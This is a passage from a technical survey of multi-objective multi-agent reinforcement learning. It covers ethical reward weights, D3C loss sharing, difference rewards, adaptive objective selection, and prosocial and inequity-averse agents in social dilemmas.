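The task is to find a weight w, as small as possible, for which every equilibrium is ethical. In an ethical equilibrium, each agent earns as much ethical reward as it can, given what the others do, and pursues its individual reward only among the policies that achieve this.

In one example, two agents walk to their destinations on a grid, and a piece of rubbish may block either one's path. An agent earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach its destination. It also receives an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and a penalty of 10 for pushing it onto the other agent.

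The method begins by finding each agent's best ethical policy, which is to take the rubbish to the bin. It then holds one agent to that policy and lists the other's policies that would be best under some weight. The weight that matters is the one at which the most ethical policy ties with the next most ethical, which here is to avoid hitting the other agent but ignore the bin:

| Agent | Uses the bin (individual, ethical) | Ignores the bin (individual, ethical) | Weight at which they tie |
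|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.59, 2.4 | 0.59, 0 | 1.18 / 2.4 = 0.49 |
| Right | 0.59, 2.4 | 2.27, 0 | 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.70 |

All these values are discounted returns. The right-hand agent has a shorter walk, so it loses more by making a detour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a small margin to the larger weight, which gives 0.71. Two agents learning independently with this weight both came to use the bin and lost about 6% of their individual reward.

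The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. Whatever the other agents do, the ethical policy must earn the most ethical reward and be the best of the ethical policies for the agent itself. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that testing for such dominance in games with many steps is an open problem.

They also assume that a weight large enough to keep an agent ethical when the others are ethical is large enough however the others behave. This is plausible when a few agents can complete the task, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child, because an agent is then most tempted to do nothing when others are already willing to act.

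Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator takes more concern than cooperating with a defector. This reverses if a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5 and mutual defection gives each player 2 instead of 1. Cooperating with a cooperator then requires a λ of only 1/3, while cooperating with a defector requires a λ of 1. If a designer checked only the first case and chose a λ just above 1/3, mutual defection would still be an equilibrium.

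### Agents that learn how much to share

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method needs a full model of the game. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents instead adjust their concern for one another while they learn. They minimise losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each agent divides its loss among all the agents' learning signals using weights that add up to 1, so sharing never changes the total loss. At the start, 99% of an agent's loss counts towards its own signal.

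The agents try to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Gemp and colleagues illustrate it with four drivers and two routes. Each route has one stretch that takes 10 minutes per car using it and another that always takes 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 65 minutes. A new shortcut then lets drivers use both of the stretches that slow with traffic and skip the 45-minute ones. All four take it and need 80 minutes each, but none gains by going back to an old route alone, which would take 85. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

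By Apt and Schäfer's formula, this network has a selfishness level of 3. When the drivers are evenly split, one who switches to the shortcut saves 15 minutes but delays two others by 10 minutes each, so total travel time rises by 5 minutes. Drivers will avoid the shortcut only if they value another driver's time at least 3/4 as much as their own.

Calculating the price of anarchy exactly is intractable in general, so D3C uses an upper bound for the small region of strategies that the agents are passing through. For each agent i, Gemp and colleagues calculate

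$$1+\Delta t\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{f_i}\frac{df_i}{dt}+\frac{\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f_i\rVert^2}{\bar\mu f_i}\right)$$

and the bound is the largest of these values. Here fᵢ is the agent's loss after sharing, xᵢ its own strategy, Δt the size of a learning step and μ̄ a constant that the designer sets. The first fraction is the rate at which the agent's loss is actually changing. The second, with μ̄ = 1, is the rate at which its own learning would reduce the loss if the others stood still. Their sum is therefore the damage that the other agents' learning does, relative to the agent's loss. If an agent with a loss of 10 should be improving by 2 per unit of time but improves by only 0.5, the others are adding 1.5, and the sum is 0.15. Like the harm score in the 2007 planning model, this measures an agent's negative impact on others, but nobody has to define harm by hand.

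Reinforcement learners use a simpler rule. Each agent makes a random change to its sharing weights and keeps it for a random number of training steps. If its loss has gone up by the end, the agent moves the weights in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

With D3C, the four drivers came close to the best possible average time. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, the price of anarchy fell from 10/9 to 1, its lowest possible value. In some learning experiments, agents lapsed into selfish behaviour for a while before cooperating again.

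D3C guarantees only that total loss is conserved. Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out any mechanism that is efficient, self-financing, attractive to every participant and stable against individual deviations all at once. D3C aims to satisfy these conditions approximately. Its bound is also local, so a low value does not rule out a bad equilibrium that the agents have not come near.

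### Goals that sharing cannot reach

D3C aims for the lowest total loss. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, asked whether the same kind of sharing could serve goals that are not weighted sums of the agents' losses. They used a smooth version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The first player's loss is

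$$\ell_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2-1)^2$$

and the second player's is the same with the numbers swapped. Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each. The total is lowest when both choose 1/2 and lose 1/2 each.

Suppose the first player keeps a share a of its loss, the second keeps a share b, and each passes the rest to the other. Setting the slope of each player's mixed loss to zero gives

$$x_1=\frac{1-b}{a+1-b},\qquad x_2=\frac{1-a}{b+1-a}$$

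Both numbers are below 1/2 when a + b > 1 and above 1/2 when a + b < 1. Sharing therefore cannot produce a target such as (0.25, 0.75), where one player gives up far more than the other. Kwon and colleagues proved that players can reach every target if they may discard part of a loss instead of passing all of it on. In a team with one shared loss, sharing has no effect, since every mixture of identical losses is the same loss.

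Kwon and colleagues also trained the four drivers on several goals, including lower emissions and more equal travel times. Drivers trained to reduce both travel time and inequality ended with a shorter average journey than drivers trained on travel time alone. This is multi-objectivisation in the strict sense, because an added objective improved the result on the original one. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term steadied learning, acting as a regulariser. This single result on a very small network shows only that fairness and efficiency need not conflict there.

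### When no stable outcome exists

So far, most of the added objectives have entered an agent's reward through a weighted sum. If agents instead combine objectives non-linearly, there may be no equilibrium. Rădulescu reports that this can happen when agents apply their preferences to results averaged over many runs.

Suppose two warehouse workers each choose between picking and packing. The team's result is (2, 0) if both pick, (0, 2) if both pack and (1, 1) if they split up. The first worker likes specialisation and scores a result by the sum of the squares of its two numbers, while the second likes balance and scores it by their product. If the first worker always chooses the same task, the second wants to choose the other one, and the first then wants to switch to match the second.

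In many games where players keep switching in response to each other, they can reach a stable outcome by choosing at random. If both workers do so here, the average result is (1, 1), which the first worker scores at 2. That worker could raise the score to 2.5 by always picking, which changes the average to (1.5, 0.5). Random choice is therefore not stable either, and the game has no equilibrium.

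If the workers score each run separately and then average the scores, random choice becomes an equilibrium. The first worker gets 4 when both choose the same task and 2 when they don't, so that worker averages 3 with either task. Rădulescu reports that scoring each run separately always reduces a one-shot game of this kind to an ordinary one, which guarantees an equilibrium. Rădulescu also reports that the two ways of scoring may have no equilibrium in common.

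The first worker's preference for extremes causes the problem in this example. Adding the minimum of the agents' average payoffs to an agent's own payoff is also non-linear, but it favours balance, so a classical fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite one-shot game.

Even when equilibria exist, they may all be worse than another outcome on every objective. Rădulescu reports cases in which agents receive the same list of rewards but weigh its entries differently, and no equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. The prisoner's dilemma becomes such a case if both players receive a list of the two original payoffs and each puts a weight of 0.9 on its own payoff and 0.1 on the other's. These weights are equivalent to λ = 1/9, so both players defect and receive (1, 1), although (3, 3) is better on both entries.

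Lin, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* that finite games with a fixed number of steps always have a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. In this weaker kind of stability, no agent can improve one of its objectives by changing only its own policy without worsening another of its own. These equilibria are exactly the ones that arise when each agent maximises a weighted sum of its objectives with positive weights, so standard methods for ordinary games can find them.

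The guarantee barely narrows down the outcome. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma treats its own payoff and the other's as two objectives, all four outcomes are Pareto–Nash equilibria, including mutual defection, because a player who switches always raises one payoff and lowers the other. Which outcome the players reach depends on the weights, with the same thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 as before.

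## Experiments on teams that share one goal

Concern for others matters less in a team with a common goal, because the team reward already gives every agent the same interest. Added objectives can then help only with learning. However, several experiments used objectives that were already part of the task. They show how a team can handle several objectives, but not whether adding one would have helped.

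### Two hints for one agent

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, who proved in 2014 that shaped copies of a reward are safe, also tried them on a single agent. It played Mario, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level. They added two objectives, one with a potential for moving right and one with a potential for height:

| Learning signal | Final score |
|---|---|
| True reward alone | 1,670 |
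| With the hint for moving right | 1,395 |
| With the hint for height | −462 |
| With both hints | 1,780 |

Neither hint can change which policy is best, yet each lowered the final score when used alone. A plausible reason is that running without jumping leads Mario into obstacles, and jumping without running makes no progress through the level. Using both hints did not raise the final score significantly over using none, but it did speed up learning, so the agent seems to have reached about the same score sooner. Comparing the pair only with the single hints would have greatly exaggerated its benefit.

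### Two predators and three hints

Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, moved on to a team of two predators chasing one prey on a 20 by 20 grid. Each can step in four directions or stay put, and a predator catches the prey by moving onto its cell. The prey moves at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks the step that takes it furthest from the two predators combined. Both predators receive a reward of 1 for a capture, whichever of them made it, and 0 at every other step.

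The researchers turned this one objective into three by copying the capture reward and adding a different potential to each copy:

- Proximity rises as a predator gets closer to the prey.
- Angle rises as the predators move to opposite sides of the prey.
- Separation rises as the predators move away from each other.

To combine the copies, each predator used adaptive objective selection, which picks one objective to follow at every step. The method needs some measure of how far to trust each objective's estimates, and Brys and colleagues found one in the way the predators stored them. Each predator covered its possible situations with 32 overlapping grids. For every cell, each grid held one number per action and objective, and the estimated return of an action was the sum of the 32 numbers for the current situation. The method then works as follows:

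1. After each move, the predator updates its estimates for all three objectives, including the two it did not follow.
2. Before the next move, it looks up the best and worst actions under each objective and checks how consistently the 32 grids favour the best one. A paired t-test, a standard statistical test for matched measurements, turns this consistency into a number.
3. It follows the objective with the most consistent grids and takes the action that this objective rates highest. One time in ten, it moves at random to explore.

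Here is an invented case with four grids and two actions:

| Objective and action | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 | Grid 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| A, right | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B, left | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, right | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

On average, objective A favours left by 2, but two of its four grids favour right. Objective B favours right by only 0.6, but all four of its grids favour right. The test statistic is about 0.2 for A and 5.2 for B, so the predator follows B and goes right. Multiplying all of A's numbers by 1,000 would not change this choice, because the average gap and the variation between grids would grow by the same factor.

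Brys and colleagues trained each version 1,000 times, for 1,000 hunts per run. They also repeated the whole experiment without first scaling the potentials to similar ranges. The table gives the number of steps to a capture, at the end of training and averaged over all of it:

| Learning signal | Scaled: end | Scaled: average | Unscaled: end | Unscaled: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture reward alone | 117 | 212 | 117 | 212 |
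| With proximity | 90 | 131 | 452 | 480 |
| With angle | 110 | 210 | 111 | 243 |
| With separation | 102 | 252 | 1,257 | 1,369 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 94 | 152 | 103 | 203 |
| Adaptive selection | 88 | 126 | 88 | 134 |

With scaled potentials, adaptive selection beat the capture reward alone by a wide margin, so multi-objectivisation worked here.

Part of the gain came from keeping the shaping signals separate. Adaptive selection did better than a weighted sum of the shaped copies, which is equivalent to ordinary shaping with one combined potential, although both used the same three hints. Adaptive selection let the predators use different hints in different places: mostly proximity when far from the prey, separation at middle distances, and angle close in, especially when both predators were on the same side of the prey. A fixed set of weights cannot do that, and Brys and colleagues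 found no weights that beat proximity alone.

However, proximity alone did nearly as well as adaptive selection. The final difference of 2 steps is within the margin of error, though adaptive selection's faster learning is statistically significant. A designer who had guessed the right hint and scaled it sensibly would have got almost the same result while storing a third as many estimates. The experiment also had no version that picked an objective at random at each step, as Jensen's scheduling algorithm did with its helpers, so it doesn't show how much the confidence test contributed.

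### Hints on the wrong scale

The shaping theorem guarantees little about learning. In the unscaled results, the best policies were unchanged, but predators with the separation hint took more than ten times as long to catch the prey as predators with no hint.

The size of the rewards explains this. Suppose the predators are 20 cells apart and the discount factor is 0.9. If one predator moves a cell further away while the other stands still, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1. If it stays where it is, it receives −2, and if it moves a cell closer, −2.9. Each extra cell of distance therefore adds 0.9 to the immediate reward, while a capture 20 steps from now is worth only about 0.12. Later shaping rewards cancel this advantage, but the predators must experience those rewards before their estimates account for them. Scaling divides the potential by 40, which reduces the 0.9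 to about 0.02.

With unscaled potentials, adaptive selection needed only about 7% more steps over all of training than with scaled ones, because its confidence test is unaffected by scale. However, one of its hints was still a reasonable size, since the angle between the predators ranges only from 0 to about 3.14. Brys and colleagues did not test it with three hints that were all far too large.

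This robustness is probably the method's main practical benefit. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, point out that a designer has to run tests to find out which hint works and at what scale. Those tests use up some of the experience that shaping was supposed to save. The follow-up *Multi-objectivization and ensembles of shapings in reinforcement learning* keeps several differently shaped signals and combines them with ensemble techniques, in which several learners contribute to each decision.

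### Traffic lights with two measures of success

Brys and colleagues also tested adaptive selection on a simulated road network with four junctions. A separate learner controlled the lights at each junction, with only that junction's queues as input. The two objectives were low average delay and high throughput. Both were part of the task, and earlier work had found them strongly correlated.

| Learning signal | Final delay (seconds) | Final throughput |
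|---|---|---|
| Delay alone | 38.9 | 1.72 |
| Throughput alone | 55.3 | 1.46 |
| Tuned weighted sum | 38.8 | 1.72 |
| Adaptive selection | 38.6 | 1.73 |

The final results are too close to separate, except for those of learners that used only throughput. Adaptive selection made learning a little faster, with about 4% less delay over the whole of training than using delay alone. A designer who cared about delay would therefore have lost very little by ignoring throughput.

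More surprisingly, the lights followed the throughput estimates more than 70% of the time, and almost always when the longer queue had a green light, although throughput was by far the worst signal on its own. This may be because throughput estimates are good once traffic is flowing but poor at the start. Learners that used only throughput took much longer to begin improving. With both signals, learners can use delay to get traffic moving, and their throughput estimates then improve from that experience.

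### Individual credit in a crowd

With two predators, each has a fair chance of working out what it did to help. This is harder for an agent in a team of 100, because the other 99 together have far more influence on the team reward than it does. In *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Yliniemi and Tumer tested whether difference rewards solve this problem when the team has two objectives.

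In their first task, 100 agents each choose one of seven bars for the evening. A bar with x guests scores xe^(−x/5), which is highest with five guests. The second objective is an even mix of two types of agent, although 70 agents are of one type and 30 of the other. Both objectives were part of the task. The researchers changed only the reward each agent learned from.

The seven bars have room for only 35 of the 100 agents at the ideal level, so the total on the first objective is highest when five agents go to each of six bars and the other 70 crowd into the seventh. A bar with five guests scores 1.84 and a bar with six scores 1.81. If agents receive the score of their own bar, an agent in the crowd gets almost nothing and would get 1.81 by becoming a sixth guest elsewhere. Everyone in the crowd has this incentive, so the other bars fill up. With a difference reward, a sixth guest gets −0.03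 and an agent in the crowd gets about 0, so the crowd stays where it is. The team reward would also fall by 0.03, but this change would be hard for an agent to detect among the effects of 99 other choices.

Agents rescaled each of their two objectives to run from 0 to 1, then combined them by a weighted sum or by multiplication. With a weighted sum, difference rewards brought the team close to its final performance in 1,500 rounds, a tenth of the training time. For every outcome that teams found with the team reward or with bar scores, difference rewards produced one that dominated it. With multiplied objectives, difference rewards improved average performance only slightly faster than the team reward did.

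Yliniemi and Tumer then reset 20 of the trained agents and made them selfish. They measured the damage by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outcomes dominates. With two objectives, this is an area. For example, measured from (0, 0), the outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 3) dominate two rectangles of area 3 that overlap by 1, so their hypervolume is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Under a weighted sum, teams with difference rewards lost 98.4% less hypervolume than teams with the team reward.

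In the second task, 50 robots attached to a heavy object had to move it to a goal quickly and with little effort. Multiplying the objectives worked better than adding them, and difference rewards with multiplication beat every other combination. Difference rewards with a weighted sum did about as well as the team reward with multiplication, so the choice of scalarisation mattered about as much as the choice between difference and team rewards. The better scalarisation differed between the two tasks.

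When the early weights in the weighted sum favoured saving effort, the robots learned to do nothing and never reached the goal. The best results came from putting all the weight on speed at first and gradually shifting it to saving effort.

### Checking against the true best outcomes

These comparisons show which reward did better, but not how close any team came to the best possible result. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, used a similar task that was small enough to solve completely. Tourists spread themselves over five sections of a beach, again with capacity and an even mix as the two objectives. The researchers scored every possible distribution and found all the Pareto-optimal outcomes, 12 for a beach with 50 tourists and 19 for a larger version with 100.

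The two objectives were again part of the task. The additions were difference rewards and two potential-based hints. The "middle" hint drew all the tourists towards the middle section, and the "spread" hint assigned a fifth of them to each section. Each version had 50 training runs:

| Learning signal | 50 tourists: optimal outcomes found | 50 tourists: average hypervolume | 100 tourists: optimal outcomes found | 100 tourists: average hypervolume |
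|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 12 | 1.98 | 19 | 3.35 |
| Difference rewards | 12 | 1.97 | 16 | 3.32 |
| Team reward, "middle" hint | 10 | 1.83 | 0 | 2.85 |
| Team reward, "spread" hint | 1 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Team reward alone | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | 2.16 |
| Own section's score | 0 | 1.19 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Random choices | 0 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.61 |

The team reward matches the goal exactly, but it never led the tourists to an optimal outcome. With 50 tourists, it was barely better than random choice. Rewarding tourists for their own section did worse than the team reward on both beaches, for the same reason that it failed in the bars. It was worse than random choice with 50 tourists but better with 100.

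The "middle" hint worked because the best outcomes overcrowd one section to keep the others pleasant, and the hint identifies which section to overcrowd. It also gave better results than difference rewards early in training. The "spread" hint steers tourists away from this solution. It did slightly better than no hint with 50 tourists but worse with 100, so a hint that seems harmless in a small team may be harmful in a larger one.

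Difference rewards needed no such insight, but Mannion and colleagues acknowledge that someone must know the exact formula for the team's score and what every agent did, and then send each agent its own reward. This is easy on a simulated beach, where each tourist affects only one section, but much harder in most real systems.

### Separate critics for team and individual rewards

Agents can also learn about each objective separately and combine the objectives only when they adjust their behaviour. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) applied this approach to four simulated bodyguards escorting a VIP past ten bystanders. The bodyguards shared a penalty for threats to the VIP, and each also received its own penalty for standing too close to the VIP or too far away. Both penalties were part of the task itself.

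The standard approach was to add the two rewards with chosen weights and train one critic per agent, where a critic is a network that predicts future reward. Sheikh and Bölöni trained a shared critic for the team reward and a separate critic for each agent's own reward. Each bodyguard then changed its policy in the direction that raised the sum of the two predictions. They also tested this design with two further improvements to the team critic, one that corrects over-optimistic predictions and one that replays informative experiences more often. The table shows the team penalty in each scene, where closer to zero is better:

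| Scene | One critic per agent | Separate critics | Separate critics with both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 |
| Red carpet | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Sheikh and Bölöni report a gain of at least 50% from the first column to the last. Separate critics alone reduced the team penalty by 17% to 22% in the three harder scenes, roughly half of the total reduction. A fairer test would have given the single critics the same improvements, and a version of the older method with the first improvement already existed. The effect on the individual penalty was larger. In the shopping mall, that penalty shrank from −1.44 to −0.30, though in the easy red-carpet scene it grew from −0.20 to −0.31.

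The bodyguards have the same goal with two critics, because if both predictions were perfect, raising their sum would be the same as maximising the sum of the two rewards. The benefit must therefore come from more accurate predictions, perhaps because a reward that depends only on an agent's distance from the VIP is easy to predict on its own. The rewards are still weighted, each with a weight of one. Multiplying one reward by ten would make its effect on the policy ten times as strong, much as with the unscaled hints in the pursuit game.

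### Credit for widening the choice

The bar guests, tourists and bodyguards all learned from a sum or product of their objectives. This favours some trade-offs over others, which may not suit a designer who wants a range to choose from. In *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2024) instead gave each agent credit for its contribution to the hypervolume of the Pareto front.

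Their method evolves a population of teams. To find an agent's credit, it replaces that agent with one that never moves and measures how much the hypervolume shrinks. Suppose the best teams score (3, 1) and (1, 3), which cover an area of 5. If replacing one agent lowers the first team's score to (2, 1), the area falls to 4, so that agent's credit is 1. If replacing another agent lowers the score to (1, 1), the area falls to 3, so that agent's credit is 2. The method then breeds new teams by picking an agent for each position from the whole population, favouring those with high credit.

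This credit also depends on how the other teams score. If a second team also scored (3, 1), removing an agent from the first would not shrink the area, so even a vital agent would get a credit of 0. This encourages variety, but it can also discard good agents because another team scored the same as theirs.

Thakar and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated rovers that earned points by observing two types of target. Each type's points formed one objective, so both objectives were part of the task. They compared the method with NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, and with a cruder version that gave every agent the hypervolume of its team's whole front. Both versions beat NSGA-II. In an easy environment with many rewards, the cruder version learned faster and ended well ahead. In a harder environment, the full method had a small advantage, based on only five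 runs.

Thakar and colleagues conclude that any agent-level credit roughly aligned with good teamwork helps considerably. But the cruder version gave every agent in a team the same credit, so it could not distinguish agents that helped the team from those that contributed little. Its lead over NSGA-II may come from how it breeds teams, which can combine agents from up to ten parents, rather than from agent-level credit.

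A later summary, *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026), reports stronger results, with improvements of up to 20% when rewards are sparse. In one example, the most valuable targets gave points only if several rovers observed them at once. A team evolved with the full method found these targets and scored 19.5 and 16.5 on its two objectives, while a team evolved without the full method scored 15.5 on each. Individual credit should matter most in this kind of task, where the team can lose the whole reward if one rover is missing.

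### Learned priorities

Two methods from 2026 let each agent decide how much weight to give each objective. In October, Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with separate credit for every objective. Their critic predicts a list of returns, and agent i's credit for an action is

$$\mathbf{A}_i = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i'\sim\pi_i}\big[\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o},(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}))\big]$$

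where **o** and **a** are all the agents' observations and actions. The second term is the average prediction if agent i chose again from its current policy and the others did the same as before. This resembles a difference reward, with the agent's usual behaviour as the default action.

Suppose the critic predicts 10 for the task and −4 for energy use, against averages of 8 and −3. The action's credit is the difference, (2, −1). An agent that weights the two equally scores the action at 0.5 and becomes more likely to repeat it, while an agent with weights of 0.2 on the task and 0.8 on energy scores it at −0.4 and becomes less likely to. To learn these weights, the agents first update their policies and collect new experience. They then evaluate that experience using the team's fixed weights, and shift their individual weights in the direction that would have made the update better for the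 team. In a more flexible version, the weights also depend on what an agent observes at each moment.

Xia and Herrmann used four standard coordination tasks for two or three agents and introduced energy use as a second objective. They judged the results on both objectives, so energy use counts as part of the task. The hypervolumes were:

| Task | Best standard learner | Credit per objective | With fixed learned weights | With changing learned weights |
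|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| Formation | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| Line | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |
| Reference | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |

Separate credit for each objective alone achieved between 70% and 97% of the final gain over the standard learners, which use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Learned weights added another 7 to 24 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The experiment therefore supports separate credit much more strongly than it supports individual priorities.

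Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work with objectives that really are additions. Their June paper assumes a sparse team reward, such as winning a game, and gives each agent further feedback on matters such as efficiency, cost or risk. Each agent's list of rewards is

$$\mathbf{R}_i = r_{\text{team}}\,\mathbf{1} + \mathbf{r}_i$$

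so every entry contains the full team reward plus a different addition. Shaped copies have the same form, but the additions here need not come from a potential. They can therefore change the equilibria, and the agents' weights have to keep them useful.

Wang and colleagues train a planner that picks each agent's weights from what the agent currently observes. The planner is trained only on the team reward and a bonus for giving different agents different weights. Their motivating example is two cars at a junction without signals. If both give most weight to speed, they may crash, and if both give most weight to safety, they may both wait. It is better for one to go and the other to yield.

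The paper's central theorem describes when such differences help. For each agent and each added objective, it measures how much a small learning step on that objective would also raise the team reward. Suppose that for the first car this effect is 3 for speed and 0 for safety, and for the second car 0 and 3:

| First car's weights (speed, safety) | Second car's weights (speed, safety) | Effect on the team reward |
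|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 6 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are equally diverse, but one doubles the benefit and the other removes it. The theorem covers only the helpful case, since it assumes that each agent favours the objectives on which it helps the team most. The diversity bonus is the same in both cases, so the planner has to learn the difference from the sparse team reward. The weights must also add up to 1, so if all of an agent's added objectives hurt the team, the planner can choose the least harmful one but cannot switch them all off.

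Wang and colleagues report better team performance in several simulated tasks and in a traffic-control scenario.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can save the designer the work of inventing added objectives. Urgun and Gungor's kitchen experiments are part of research on using language models to design such rewards. In these experiments, small bonuses helped chefs learn when they had learned nothing from the sparse reward. The bonuses supplement the true objective, which is still to deliver soup.

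Writing a separate reward for each agent creates a new credit problem, which is to work out which rewards helped the team. For example, if a language model rewrites the rewards of two chefs, one new reward might lead to two more soups per game and the other to two fewer. The team's score would not change, so a model given only that score would have no basis for keeping the first reward and replacing the second, and might discard both.

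The designer could apply the idea behind difference rewards here by changing one agent's reward at a time and retraining the team. That would show a gain of two soups for one change and a loss of two for the other, if the effects are independent. With ten agents, it would take ten extra training runs for every new set of rewards. Giving the language model a record of what each agent did, such as who filled the pot and who passed the onions, would take less computation, but the model would have to infer which actions led to more soup.

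*COSAC*, the 2026 method for language-model agents that act in a fixed order, uses no individual objectives. The agents learn from the team reward alone, and the method focuses on dividing the credit for it among them. This means a badly written individual bonus can't set one agent against another. But dividing the credit helps only if the team earns some reward, and the chefs who learned from deliveries alone never earned any.

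## Experiments in social dilemmas

A designer can calculate how much concern for others makes cooperation stable in a small game, but agents in a larger game may still never learn how to cooperate. An added social objective can therefore help by making cooperation more rewarding, easier to learn, or both. In the following experiments, each agent starts with an individual reward, so both effects are possible.

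### Learning to trust a partner

The stag hunt is a game in which cooperation is already stable but risky. Two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) simulates a version in which each player gets 2 if both hunt, a forager gets 1 whatever the other does, and a lone hunter gets some lower payoff g. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage. Learners often end up foraging because a little doubt about the partner is enough to make hunting look unwise.

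Peysakhovich and Lerer gave player i the reward

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

where R_j is the partner's payoff. They compared selfish players (α = 0) with players who weighed both payoffs equally (α = 0.5). Suppose g is −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks the other will hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. With α = 0.5, a mismatch is worth −0.5 whichever player is the lone hunter, and the required probability falls to 0.375. Both foraging is still an equilibrium, but the players are now less likely to slide into it.

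Making one of the two players prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial player also tended to earn a higher original payoff, because its willingness to hunt taught its partner to hunt. A designer who cares only about one agent's payoff can therefore gain by making that agent care about its partner's payoff. This fits the strict definition of multi-objectivisation. The extra term changes the agent's incentives, but the gain comes from steering the learners to a better equilibrium of the original game.

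The effect was weaker in larger groups. With five players in a star-shaped network, a prosocial player at the centre greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played each other, a single prosocial player had little effect. In a third game, each player chose an effort level, and the lowest effort determined the common payoff. The group coordinated poorly in this game even when all five players were prosocial.

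Learning could also fail for reasons largely unrelated to payoffs. On a 5 by 5 grid, two agents got 5 points each for stepping onto a stag together, 1 point for a plant and a penalty for stepping onto the stag alone. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so early random moves usually ended with one agent meeting it alone, and even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. In a different grid game, agents could pick young plants for 1 point or wait for them to mature, when each plant gave both agents 2 points. Random moves often led agents to mature plants, and one prosocial agent was enough to help.

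Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a true social dilemma, as the prisoner's dilemma thresholds also imply. Including the partner's payoff in the agent's reward adds noise when the agent has little influence over that payoff.

### Guilt and envy in the orchard

Two apple-picking games have become standard tests of cooperation in learning agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch the agents strip bare never recovers. An apple is worth 1 point in both games. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

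Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents on these games with a reward from behavioural economics:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i,\qquad B_i=\sum_{j:\,r_j>r_i}\frac{r_j-r_i}{N-1},\qquad A_i=\sum_{j:\,r_j<r_i}\frac{r_i-r_j}{N-1}$$

In a group of N agents, B measures how far agent i is behind the others, and A measures how far it is ahead. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt. Since agents eat apples at different moments, the comparison uses a running total for each agent in which older rewards fade. The best settings they found were α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 4 each, the guilt penalty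 is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 for the leader, and the envy penalty is 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 for each of the others.

They measured the group's total reward, its equality and its sustainability. Equality is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

where R_i is agent i's total for the episode. It is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0.2 if one of five agents earns everything. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards. A group that strips the orchard in the first 200 of 1,000 steps scores about 100, while one that harvests steadily scores about 500.

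Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning, and total reward was far higher than for selfish agents. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could preserve the orchard by fining agents that picked too much. However, the fines used up a large part of the reward the group had saved. A later paper on the same games reports Hughes and colleagues' best totals as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest.

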